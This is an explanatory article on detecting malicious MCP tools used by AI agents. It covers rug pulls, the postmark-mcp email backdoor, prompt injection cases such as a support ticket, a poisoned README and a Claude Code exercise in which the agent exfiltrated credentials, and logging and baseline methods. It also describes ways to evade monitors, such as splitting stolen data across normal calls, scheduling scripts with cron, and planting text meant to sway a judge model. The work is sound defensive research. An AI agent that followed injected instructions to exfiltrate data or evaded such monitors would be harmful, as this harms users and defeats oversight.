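# Detecting malicious tool activity in AI agent systems with behavioural baselines and sandboxes

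## How do AI agents use tools, and how can a tool turn malicious?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it has finished the task. The agent's tools are the programs and online services that carry out these actions, such as reading files, searching the web, sending email, running code or moving money. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a similar definition of an agent because it covers both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines.

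Some tools work against the people who use them. Defenders look for malicious activity in records of which files a tool opens, which addresses it contacts and what data it sends. They compare these records with a baseline, which is a profile of the tool's normal behaviour, and run tools inside sandboxes, which are confined environments that limit what a program can reach. Both methods depend on how agents and tools exchange messages and where an attacker can get into that exchange.

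### One request, step by step

The main standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over MCP. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat window or a code editor. It contains the MCP client, which exchanges messages with the servers.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a customer about an unpaid invoice. The client first requests a list of tools from each connected server. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, each entry contains a tool's name, a description of what it does and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The host adds these entries to the model's input, along with the user's request. The model picks a tool and outputs a tool call, which is a short structured message. A sample call that Model Context Protocol (2026)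 published with the July 2026 version of the standard contains the tool name "search" and one argument, "otters". A call to an email tool would contain an address, a subject line and a body. The client forwards the call to the server, which runs its code and returns a response. The response is added to the model's input, and the model then calls another tool or answers the user.

The model sees a tool's description, its own calls and the tool's responses, but never the code that ran in between. If an email tool returns "sent", that response doesn't show what else the tool did with the message. The description and responses all reach the model as text, so any of them can contain instructions.

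A person can review a model's tool calls before they run. The Model Context Protocol rules for tools recommend that a human always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol's overview acknowledges that the standard cannot enforce its own security principles. People also review calls less carefully as they approve more of them. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineering account of its agents, reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts.

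### Local and remote servers

A local MCP server is a program on the user's own computer. The client starts it as a separate process and exchanges messages with it directly. The Model Context Protocol guide to local servers warns that such a server "runs with your user account permissions", so it can do anything to files that the user could. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this further weakens the approval prompt, because the user approves a call based on its declared arguments, but the server process has the user's file permissions whatever those arguments are. For example, someone who approves "add this file to the project" is running a program that could also read their private keys.

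A remote server runs on its operator's machines and communicates over the web. It cannot directly access the user's disk, only what the agent sends it and any accounts the user has connected. The user cannot see its code, and the operator can change that code, and therefore the tool's behaviour, at any time after the user has approved it. Anthropic considers the distinction between local and remote tools more important than it seems, because someone can read a local tool's code and pin its version.

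Users get that advantage only if they act on it. The sample launch command in the local-server guide names a package without a version number, so it does not specify which release will run, and it includes a flag that confirms installation automatically.

### The scale of tool use

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the largest survey of public agent tools. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or making a payment. Human checkers agreed with this sorting in 81% of cases. The number of public tools grew from about 4,888 in January 2025 to some 177,000 thirteen months later. Over the whole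 period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

The 65% is weighted by downloads. Without weighting, action tools make up 36% of the collection. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. But an installed server may receive thousands of tool calls or none, so the trend is good evidence of what developers install but weaker evidence of what agents do.

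The growth still matters to defenders, because a hijacked agent can only do harm through the tools it has. It is also concentrated in tools that are hard to profile. General-purpose servers, which let an agent control a browser or run arbitrary code, went from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved action capabilities. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a narrow range of normal behaviour, but a browser tool, as Stein notes, can download either a necessary file or malware in the course of ordinary use.

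### Three routes to malicious activity

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) distinguishes outsiders who plant instructions in data, suppliers who control the server, and agents that cause harm with no attacker involved, for instance by exposing a password while trying to fix a bug. When a supplier's tool becomes malicious after a period of normal use, detectors can compare its behaviour with that earlier record. This doesn't work if the tool was malicious from its first run, because a baseline learned from it would include the attack.

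Some tools are malicious from the start, and publishing one is easy. Errico and colleagues point out that the MCP registry requires publishers to prove they own a code repository or a web domain, but does not require a code review. A malicious local server can run any code on the user's machine. If it copies private keys and sends them away, the traces are a file read and an outgoing network connection, both from the server's own process.

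A subtler version leaves neither. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which a weather server with no access to the user's bank instructs the assistant to query a separate banking server on its behalf. The banking server does its normal job, because the assistant has permission to query it. The record of tool calls stands out because it contains a bank query in the middle of a question about the weather.

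Security researchers call it a rug pull when a trusted tool is later altered to do harm. *ETDI* (2025) defines the term as a malicious change to a tool's functions, data access or permissions after the user has consented, and gives the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider rewrites the server code weeks after installation. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists several methods. The attacker can replace the tool's description, redirect the tool to another server, put a backdoor in the code behind an unchanged interface, or compromise a software library on which the tool depends. The attacker can also make the change gradually, in steps that are each too small to raise an alarm.

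A tool can also turn malicious when attackers hijack its publisher. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909*, an entry in a public database of harmful packages, covers three releases of the MCP server from Postman, which makes software for testing online services. The entry links them to Shai-Hulud 2.0, a wider attack on the package registry npm.

The traces of a rug pull depend on what changed. A changed tool description is visible to anyone who compares the new tool list with the old one. MCP lets a server announce that its list has changed, but *MCP-38* reports that current clients do not alert the user when a definition changes. New code in a local tool changes files on disk, whereas new code on a remote server changes nothing the user can inspect. The user may notice different responses or unfamiliar requests to connected accounts, or may see nothing at all.

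An attacker can misuse legitimate tools through prompt injection, which means placing hostile instructions in text that the agent will read. Errico and colleagues describe a customer's support ticket with instructions for the agent to collect logs from every data warehouse it can reach and upload them to an outside address "for analysis". The ticket system, the warehouse connector and the upload tool all work as designed. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) estimates that 27.2% of MCP servers expose at least one tool that an attacker could use in such a chain. The estimate is based on what the tools can do, and many of these capabilities are legitimate. An email tool, for example, has to be able to send data out.

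The success rate of prompt injection varies widely with the setting. Anthropic reports that, on a public benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since superseded, worked about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. But in a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at the company tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included steps to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, nothing marked them as someone else's.

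Flaws in legitimate tools make this route more dangerous. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) documents two in Anthropic's official server for Git, the program that developers use to track changes to code. Before a fix in December 2025, the server passed arguments to Git without cleaning them and did not check that requested paths were inside the permitted project. Huang and colleagues found another flaw that let an agent add a file from outside the project and then read its contents by requesting recent changes. They confirmed 150 cases of this general kind by planting fake credentials outside each tool's permitted area and checking whether the tool returned them. The tests began at the tool call, so they measure what a misled agent could obtain, but not how easy it is to mislead one.

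Misuse of this sort usually leaves traces such as a file read from an unusual location, an unexpected path among the arguments, or an upload to an unfamiliar address, but sometimes it leaves less. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned response has steered an agent into sending data out, the log "just shows a successful, authorized API call" (a request to an online service), and concludes that no signal remains afterwards. That is right for a single log entry, but it seems too pessimistic when a defender has kept the whole session (the full record of one agent run). Opening a credentials file just before an upload is suspicious even when each step had permission.

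### The postmark-mcp incident

In September 2025, a rug pull reached real users through an email tool. Postmark is a commercial service that sends email for other companies' software. Its owner kept the code for a genuine MCP server on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and another developer copied that code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Postmark later said it had no involvement with the package.

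The most useful account is Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), which prints the full code of release 1.0.18. The package first appeared on 15 September, and release 1.0.18 came out on 17 September. By the time the security firm Koi disclosed the backdoor on 25 September, the package was no longer on npm. Releases up to 1.0.15 worked as intended. The malicious code was added in release 1.0.16, which OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also lists as the first harmful version.

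The change was one line, which added a blind copy to an address at giftshop.club. When the model called the "sendEmail" tool with a recipient, a subject and a body, the server assembled a message with the usual fields and the blind copy, then passed it to Postmark as usual. Postmark delivered it to both the recipient and the giftshop.club address.

Almost none of the obvious records would have shown this. The agent's tool call contained no blind copy, because the tool has no argument for one. The response to the model included a message number, the recipient and the subject, but not the extra address. The server's own log line also omitted that address. The version number didn't help either, because the code of release 1.0.18 still reported its version to clients as 1.0.0.

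Network records would not have helped much more. The altered tool contacted Postmark, just as the original had, so a check on destinations alone would have found nothing unusual. Postmark's servers then sent the stolen copies to the attacker without routing them back through the victim's network, so blocking giftshop.club at the network boundary, as Snyk advised, could not have stopped them by itself. The evidence was in the contents of the request to Postmark and in the email logs, which both Snyk and Koi told users to search.

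The Hacker News (2025) reports that the tool was downloaded 1,643 times in total. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but described these figures as guesses. They assume that a fifth of weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation. Koi also wrote that the tool copied every email, but in the code that Snyk published, the companion tool for template-based messages has no blind copy. Koi described users trusting the tool for months before it turned malicious, whereas Snyk's dates indicate that it behaved normally for only about two days. A defender would therefore have had about two days of data from which to learn its normal behaviour.

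Deleting the package from npm did not disable the copies that users had already installed.

### Why review before installation cannot settle the matter

Review would have caught the malicious change in postmark-mcp if anyone had compared release 1.0.16 with 1.0.15. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) stresses that the attacker did nothing to disguise the code. But a reviewer who checked only 1.0.15 would have been right to approve it and would not have seen the change in the next release. Pinning narrows this gap for local tools by fixing the approved version or tool definition so that any change stands out. For remote servers, *MCPThreatHive* (2026) observes that the protocol offers no way to tie an audit to the server's later behaviour.

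Trying a tool out before approving it has the same weakness. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and would have passed a short trial. After its second use, it switched to a hostile description that steered the client into exposing the user's messages.

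Better code review would still miss some attacks because, as Errico and colleagues point out, it assumes that a program's behaviour follows from source code that someone can inspect in advance. An agent chooses its sequence of tool calls as it works, in response to the data it meets, so nobody can list those sequences beforehand. A reviewer can establish that a GitHub connector is free of malware, but the connector will still deliver a poisoned document to the model if an attacker later writes one. Review is worth doing because it removes crude attacks with little effort, but defenders also have to observe what a tool does while it runs.

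### How to measure a detector

Tests of such observation report their results in four standard measures. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 sessions, of which 100 contain an attack:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall means little without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. With the same detector, precision falls as attacks become rarer.

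Many detectors give each session a suspicion score and let the user choose the threshold for an alert. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises these scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless sessions score 0.5 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would produce more alerts than a security team could handle, a high value does not guarantee good recall at an acceptable false-positive rate.

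## What can be recorded while a tool runs?

A detector can only use recorded activity. Defenders have five main sources of records: the agent's application log, a gateway (a relay between the agent and its tools), the operating system, the network, and the audit logs of the online services that tools call. A theft that is obvious in one source can leave no trace in another.

In this invented example, a local MCP server offers a tool called "upload_report", which copies a report to the company's online storage. An attacker has altered the server's code so that the tool also reads the user's private key, a file that lets the user log in to other machines, and uploads it to a shared folder on the same storage service. When the user asks the agent to upload report.pdf, the recorders write the following:

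| Recorder | Entry | What it misses | Could the tool or agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's application log | Called upload_report with "report.pdf"; result "uploaded" | Anything the tool's code does beyond its response | Yes, if the log is in a place where the user's programs can write |
| Gateway | Session 41, server "reports": the same call and the same response | The tool's code; calls that bypass the gateway | Not if it runs on another machine, but the tool supplies the response |
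| Operating system | Process 4121, started by the agent, opened report.pdf, opened private_key, connected to the storage service | The reason for the action; the contents of encrypted uploads | Only with control of the kernel or administrator rights |
| Network | Laptop to storage service, 64 kilobytes sent | File names, contents, and which program sent them | Not if it runs on another machine, but the tool can imitate normal traffic |
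| Storage service's audit log | User's account added report.pdf to "Reports" and private_key to "Shared" | Activity on the laptop; uploads to other people's accounts | Only if the account has rights over the log |

Only the operating system and the storage service record the key by name.

### The agent's own log

The program that runs an agent can log each model request and tool call as it happens. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the records systems produce about their own activity, is drafting conventions for these logs. Their basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes a span for an agent run, which can contain the agent's name and version, the model, the amount of text processed, and an identifier that groups the records of one conversation. The project's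 *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds a span for each tool call, with the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, and an error type if the call failed. This span can also include the call's arguments and result, but software should leave them out by default.

Storing the tool's description with every call helps against rug pulls, because a changed description would appear in the next span. But the fields for a tool call do not include the tool's version, so they would not have distinguished the harmless release of postmark-mcp from the harmful one. In the upload example, the default log shows only that upload_report ran and succeeded. Turning on argument logging adds "report.pdf". The key appears in neither log, because the server's code stole it without making a tool call.

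The recorded data can also include fields specific to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), such as the method name and a session identifier. An MCP proposal documents how a client can put a trace identifier inside each tool call. An honest server can copy this identifier into its own spans, which lets a defender match the client's and server's records of the call.

These conventions are unfinished. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.39 introduced the MCP fields, and version 1.37 had already renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. Software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old format by default, so a search for the current field names can find nothing in an older product's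 logs.

More importantly, the agent's framework does not record what a tool starts outside it. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can create a script, run it and end the process within milliseconds, before an application-level monitor has read anything. A local tool may also be able to edit the log, because it runs with the user's file permissions. Sending each span to another machine immediately protects the entries already sent, but a compromised agent can still write false ones afterwards.

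### The gateway

A gateway relays messages between agents and MCP servers, so it can store every tool list, call and response without relying on the agent's account of them. Errico and colleagues propose using the gateway as the single point where an organisation applies its controls to all servers.

Continuous recording matters because a tool list can change during a session. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions at both the application and operating-system levels, but saved the tool list only at the start. They acknowledge that this would miss later changes. A gateway that saved every list would have captured the hostile description in the WhatsApp demonstration, where the server switched descriptions after its second use.

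Messages between a client and a local server never cross the network, so the gateway records them only if someone has configured the host application to route them through it. Agents also have built-in tools, such as a command shell or a file reader, that do not use MCP, so the gateway does not record their calls. The gateway stores the server's responses as sent, and these may be incomplete. In the example, the response "uploaded" is true but leaves out the second file.

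### The operating system

To open a file, start another program or connect to the network, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each such request is a system call. Recording system calls captures the tool's actions regardless of what instructions the model received or which framework runs the agent.

On Linux, defenders often collect these records with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any that might run forever or read memory it should not. An administrator then attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel where it will run. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes three kinds of hook. Security hooks run before a sensitive operation completes and can block it. Tracepoints run after an event, so they can only record it. Kprobes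 attach to any kernel routine and collect information about it.

The choice of hook affects the accuracy of the record. A program that logs every request to read a file would list the private key even if the kernel had refused access. Agent-Warden, a recorder for agents by Cui and colleagues, avoids this by waiting for the kernel to return a result and logging only reads and writes that moved data.

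The volume of events is a practical problem. King and colleagues collected an average of about 3,500 events per session. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), a review of 54 studies, reports concerns in 12 of them about scaling beyond 100,000 system calls a second. Recorders therefore often discard irrelevant events inside the kernel, for instance by keeping only events from the agent and the programs it started.

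A defender also has to know which session an event belongs to. King and colleagues ran each session in its own container, an isolated group of processes, with its own recorder. In a test of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong session's log. The method does not yet cover agents built into code editors or desktop applications, which many developers use. It also does not assign events to individual tool calls within a session.

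Kernel records are harder to alter than application logs because the recorder can run outside the agent's reach. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a defence built on eBPF that runs under a separate user account and that only an administrator can install. This protection assumes that the kernel and the program that loads the recorder are sound. It is weaker if the agent has administrator rights or if the recorder shares the agent's container. King and colleagues ran their recorder inside the container and accept that a malicious agent could in principle interfere with it. A recorder on the host misses most of the detail when the tool runs in a virtual machine, because the virtual machine has its own kernel.

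### The network and the online service

Network equipment can record which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent. Encryption normally hides the contents. The altered upload tool sends the key to the same service as the report, so the network record differs only by a few extra kilobytes, which normal variation in report size would hide. An organisation can decrypt and inspect this traffic at a proxy, but its staff could then also read everyone's legitimate traffic. A tool on the laptop cannot edit a router's log, but it can send data to an ordinary destination, as postmark-mcp did.

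The storage service's audit log is much more useful here because it identifies the file and the shared folder. However, the tool acts with the user's login, so the log records the upload under the user's account. The entry alone does not show whether the user, the agent or the tool's hidden code was responsible. If the tool had used the attacker's account, the user would have had no access to the log.

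### When the tool runs on someone else's machine

If upload_report were a remote tool, the operating-system record on the laptop would contain only the agent's own connection to the server. The defender could still inspect the traffic to the server, its responses, and the audit logs of any accounts the user has connected. The trace identifier in a tool call adds little if the server's operator is malicious, because the operator decides what the server records and whether to share it.

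The operator would have to persuade the agent to read the private key and include it in a tool call to steal it, and a gateway would record that call. But the user wants the agent to send the report, and once it arrives, nobody on the user's side can record whether the operator keeps a second copy. Wang, Liu and colleagues note in *MCPGuard* (2025) that MCP does not require operators to sign new versions or keep an auditable history of changes.

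### The gap between intent and effect

Application logs contain the request and the model's responses, which help explain why an agent acted, while system logs contain the files, programs and connections involved. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to tidy up code but follows instructions on a hostile web page and inserts a backdoor. The application log contains a successful "execute script" call, and the system log contains a command shell writing to a file. Both entries would look much the same if the agent had only tidied the code.

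King and colleagues measured how much application records and system-call records each help detect attacks. They trained or prompted ten detectors on each kind of record and on both together, then averaged the detectors' AUROC for each of 12 attack types. When a tool silently copied credentials into a log file, the average was 0.586 with application records, close to guessing, and 0.976 with system-call records. Application records worked better when the agent retrieved documents containing planted hostile text (0.906 versus 0.703), because the text changed the agent's answer but caused no distinctive system calls. Adding system-call records to application records raised the average for all 12 types.

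These scores come from tests on types of attack that were already in the detectors' training data or examples. King and colleagues also counted a session as malicious only if the recorders had captured the attack's effect, so the scores don't cover attacks that both recorders missed. The researchers list three types that both would miss: tools that return false content, signals hidden in the timing between calls, and messages hidden in blank spaces.

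The combined detectors received both sets of measurements, but nothing linked a particular model response to the system calls that followed it. An investigator needs that link to establish which instruction led to the theft.

### How AgentSight links the two

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues released as open-source software in 2025, builds the link in five steps.

1. It reads the model traffic. An agent and its model provider exchange encrypted messages, so AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the functions in the agent's encryption library that send and receive them. The probes copy each message before encryption or after decryption, without any change to the agent's code.
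2. It records kernel events, including program starts, file openings and network connections.
3. It follows process descent. Whenever the agent or one of its programs starts another, AgentSight adds the new process to a family tree, and it discards events from outside the tree.
4. It matches events to model responses by time and by arguments. An action counts as close in time if it follows a response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The arguments match if a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.
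5. It passes the merged record to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model writes an assessment and gives a confidence score.

In the upload example, the name "report.pdf" would link the model's response to the opening of that file. The same process would also open the key at about the same time, but the response never mentioned a key. The second model would receive both events and could detect the mismatch.

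Zheng and colleagues tested a comparable attack. They told a coding agent to download and build a program whose README, the file that introduces a software project, pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them, read the system's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, which looked like a step of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model classified the session as an attack with high confidence.

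Merging greatly reduced how much the second model had to read, but that reduction doesn't measure how well the system detects attacks. Of the three case studies, only the README attack concerned security. The other two involved an agent that kept repeating a failed search and six agents that interfered with each other. Calculating recall or a false-positive rate would require a larger set of attacks and harmless sessions. The second model also reads text that the attacker wrote, and Kashyap and colleagues class AgentSight among the systems whose decisions injected text could influence. They also note that it detects attacks but does not block them.

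Recording slows the agent only slightly. Zheng and colleagues timed three tasks, each run three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a program, an average of 2.9%. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later ran similar tasks five times each with a newer version of the same coding agent and measured delays of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The differences between tasks may be largely noise, because the delay for writing code halved between the two tests while the delay for compiling quadrupled. Neither set of timings measures the resources used by the second model's review.

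Detection has had less scrutiny. Bao et al., Cui et al., Kashyap et al. and King et al. all discuss AgentSight in papers from September to November 2026, but none measures how many attacks it catches.

### Effects that outlast the session

AgentSight's links depend on process descent and short delays, so an attacker can break them by leaving behind code that runs later. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that writes a hostile script and adds it to cron, the Linux scheduler. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. The application log records the job's creation but not its execution. A system-level recorder can capture the execution and trace the script back to the agent's process, but not to a particular exchange with the model. AgentSight would miss the execution because cron does not descend from the agent and the delay is far longer than half a second.

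Bao and colleagues responded by building AgentLoupe, a recorder that gives each new prompt a label inside the kernel. Any file the agent writes receives the label, and any process that later opens the file inherits it. In the cron test, the label traced the attacker's connection back to the exchange that had produced the script. The method also worked when one session planted an instruction in a project file and a later session followed it. Agent-Warden marks files and processes in a similar way and adds 0.2–3.5% to running time, but it does not read the model traffic, so it cannot recover the instruction behind an action.

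AgentLoupe's evidence consists of those two cases. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that AgentSight would have failed both, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. They have not measured how often their labels attach to innocent activity or go missing. This matters because a label that spreads through every shared file would soon link unrelated activity. Their recorder slowed the three tasks by 4.5–8%.

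### The privacy cost of detailed logs

The fields most useful for catching a theft are often the most sensitive. A log that keeps tool responses copies whatever the tool returns, such as a contract's text or the passwords in a file, and anyone with access to the log can read it. OpenTelemetry cites storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules as reasons not to record model instructions, inputs and outputs by default. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends storing this content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the main log.

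The default protects privacy but makes investigations harder. If a hijacked agent uploads a customer database, a log without arguments may contain only the upload tool's name and the time. A defender who turns on content recording after the incident cannot recover what the earlier calls contained.

Recorders outside the application can also capture sensitive data. AgentSight copies whole conversations with the model, whether or not the agent's developer chose to log them. System-call records can contain full command lines and file paths, and a path alone may reveal a client's name or a medical condition. The MCP fields can include such details too. One of OpenTelemetry's sample values for a resource address is the path of a PDF in a user's documents folder.

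Some detection may be possible with much less data. Several of the detectors that King and colleagues tested used only 86 numbers per session, such as counts of system calls and of distinct network addresses, with no file names or message text. An organisation could calculate these numbers and delete the underlying records soon afterwards. Its detector would still raise alerts, but an investigator could no longer find out which file had been sent out.

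## How is a tool's normal behaviour profiled?

The idea of comparing activity with a baseline is older than AI agents. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning argued that someone who breaks into a computer will use it differently from its regular users. Denning's model keeps a statistical profile of how each subject, such as a user or a program, normally uses each object, such as a file. One of its tests, still in common use, calculates the average and spread of a quantity from past activity and flags any value too far from the average.

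Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. They chose programs that run with administrator rights, because these can do more damage than ordinary users and behave more consistently. For each program they recorded the order of its system calls and ignored the arguments, such as file names. They ran their main test program, the mail delivery program sendmail, on 112 messages designed to cover its normal uses, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. After about the first 3,000 calls, almost no new patterns appeared. A baseline depends on this levelling off, because a program that kept producing new patterns in normal use would set off constant false alarms.

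### Short sequences of system calls

Forrest and colleagues originally stored pairs of system calls and the distance between them. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji switched to exact sequences of consecutive calls in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998). Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter later called this version stide, for "sequence time-delay embedding", in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*.

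Suppose that a tool makes these calls during training: open, read, close, connect, send, receive, close. A window of three calls, moved along one call at a time, gives five sequences:

- open, read, close
- read, close, connect
- close, connect, send
- connect, send, receive
- send, receive, close

These five sequences are the whole baseline. The tool later makes the calls open, read, close, open, read, connect, send. This trace also has five windows:

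| Window in the new trace | In the baseline? | Closest baseline sequence | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, read, close | Yes | open, read, close | 0 |
| read, close, open | No | read, close, connect | 1 |
| close, open, read | No | close, connect, send | 2 |
| open, read, connect | No | open, read, close | 1 |
| read, connect, send | No | close, connect, send | 1 |

Four of the five windows are new, a mismatch rate of 80%. But the rate depends on the length of the trace, and the same four mismatches among 50,000 windows would be only 0.008%. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore preferred to divide the largest difference in the last column by the window length. Here that gives 2/3 (about 0.67), however long the tool has been running. With windows of ten calls, most of the successful attacks they tested scored between 0.5 and 0.7, although one scored as low as 0.2. The profile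 of sendmail needed only 1,318 sequences.

The mismatches in the example arise because the tool opens a second file before it connects. If it had opened a private key in place of its usual file and sent the contents to an attacker, the order of calls would have matched the training trace exactly. Stide would have detected no mismatches, because it does not check which file the tool opens or which address it contacts.

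### A baseline for a weather tool

A useful baseline for a tool therefore also includes some arguments, mainly the files it reads and the hosts (outside machines or services) it contacts. In an invented example, a defender records five normal calls to a local tool that fetches weather forecasts. The calls send 470, 490, 500, 510 and 530 bytes. The average is 2,500 / 5 = 500 bytes, and the calls differ from it by −30, −10, 0, 10 and 30 bytes. The squares of these differences add up to 2,000, so the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(2,000 / 5) = 20 bytes. A real baseline would need far more than five calls.

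The defender calculates the usual call rate in the same way from hourly counts, and lists every host, file, child process (a program that the tool starts) and hour of use in the records. Two new calls then arrive:

| Feature | Baseline | Normal call | Suspicious call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts contacted | Weather service | Weather service | Weather service and an unknown host |
| Files read | Settings file, list of cities | Settings file | Settings file and private key |
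| Child processes | None | None | None |
| Bytes sent | Average 500, standard deviation 20 | 515 | 2,900 |
| Calls in the past hour | Average 6, standard deviation 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Hour of use | 08:00 to 18:00 | 10:00 | 14:00 |

The detector checks hosts, files, child processes and hours with a set-membership test, which flags anything not on the list. It flags data volume or call rate when the new value is more than three standard deviations from the average. The normal call's data volume is (515 − 500) / 20 = 0.75 standard deviations above average, and its call rate is (7 − 6) / 2 = 0.5 above. The suspicious call's data volume is (2,900 − 500) / 20 = 120 standard deviations above average, while its call rate is 1 above.

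If each flag counts as one point, the normal call scores 0 and the suspicious call scores 3, for the new host, the new file and the volume. The call rate and the hour look normal because the theft happens during a forecast the user requested.

An attacker who controls the weather service could avoid two of these flags. The tool could send the key to the usual host, hiding 20 bytes of it in each call. A key of 2,400 bytes would take 120 calls, each about one standard deviation above the average size. Only the set-membership test on files would catch the theft, when the tool first read the key.

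The three-deviation limit also produces false alarms. If normal upload sizes follow a bell curve, about 3 calls in 1,000 will exceed it by chance. But real upload sizes often include a few very large values. Denning noted that, for any distribution, at most 1/d² of the values can be more than d standard deviations from the average. For d = 3 that is 1/9, or up to 111 false alarms in 1,000 calls.

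### Profiles of tools, versions, agents and users

The weather tool has a single profile for everyone who uses it. This provides plenty of data, but the same program can behave quite differently in different places. Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the same printing program on the same operating system at two universities. The two profiles shared only 141 sequences, 40% of one and 29% of the other. Each profile still detected the one attack the researchers tried. A ready-made profile from a tool's supplier might therefore catch attacks, but it would probably also raise many false alarms at a new site.

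Forrest and colleagues made their databases specific to a software version to avoid mixing old and new behaviour. But starting from nothing at each release is dangerous. A defender who began a new profile with postmark-mcp 1.0.16, the release that added the hidden blind copy, would have learned the theft as normal. It seems safer to compare a new release's first calls with the old release's profile, and to start a new profile only after explaining the differences. For postmark-mcp, the old profile would have needed to include the fields of each request to Postmark, because the new release contacted the same host.

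Tool profiles miss attacks in which a hijacked agent uses legitimate tools normally. *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026), guidance from the security company CrowdStrike, recommends a baseline for each agent. An invoicing agent that suddenly read source code would deviate from its baseline even if the file-reading tool behaved as usual. But normal behaviour is harder to define for an agent than for a tool. Errico and colleagues point out that people expect an agent to try another approach after an error, so an unfamiliar series of tool calls may be part of its normal work.

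A profile of each user can help when an attacker takes over someone's account. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss such attacks, since the programs would still run normally. User profiles are less stable than program profiles, because people do more varied things and change their habits. Each profile also has less data behind it. An organisation with 50 tools and 200 users would need 10,000 profiles to cover every pairing of tool and user, so 100,000 recorded calls would average only ten per profile.

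### Learned and declared profiles

A developer can also declare in advance what a tool needs. *AgentBound* (2025) proposes that each MCP server come with a manifest listing the general kinds of access it may have, such as reading files or contacting the network. The user then narrows each entry to a particular directory or web address when they first run the server. The weather tool's manifest might allow it to read files and use the network, and the user would limit it to its own folder and the weather service.

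*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a fuller template, a manifest that contains the tool's identity and version, the operations it offers and their argument types, the permissions it requests, and a time limit on those permissions. The publisher signs the manifest cryptographically so that others can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it.

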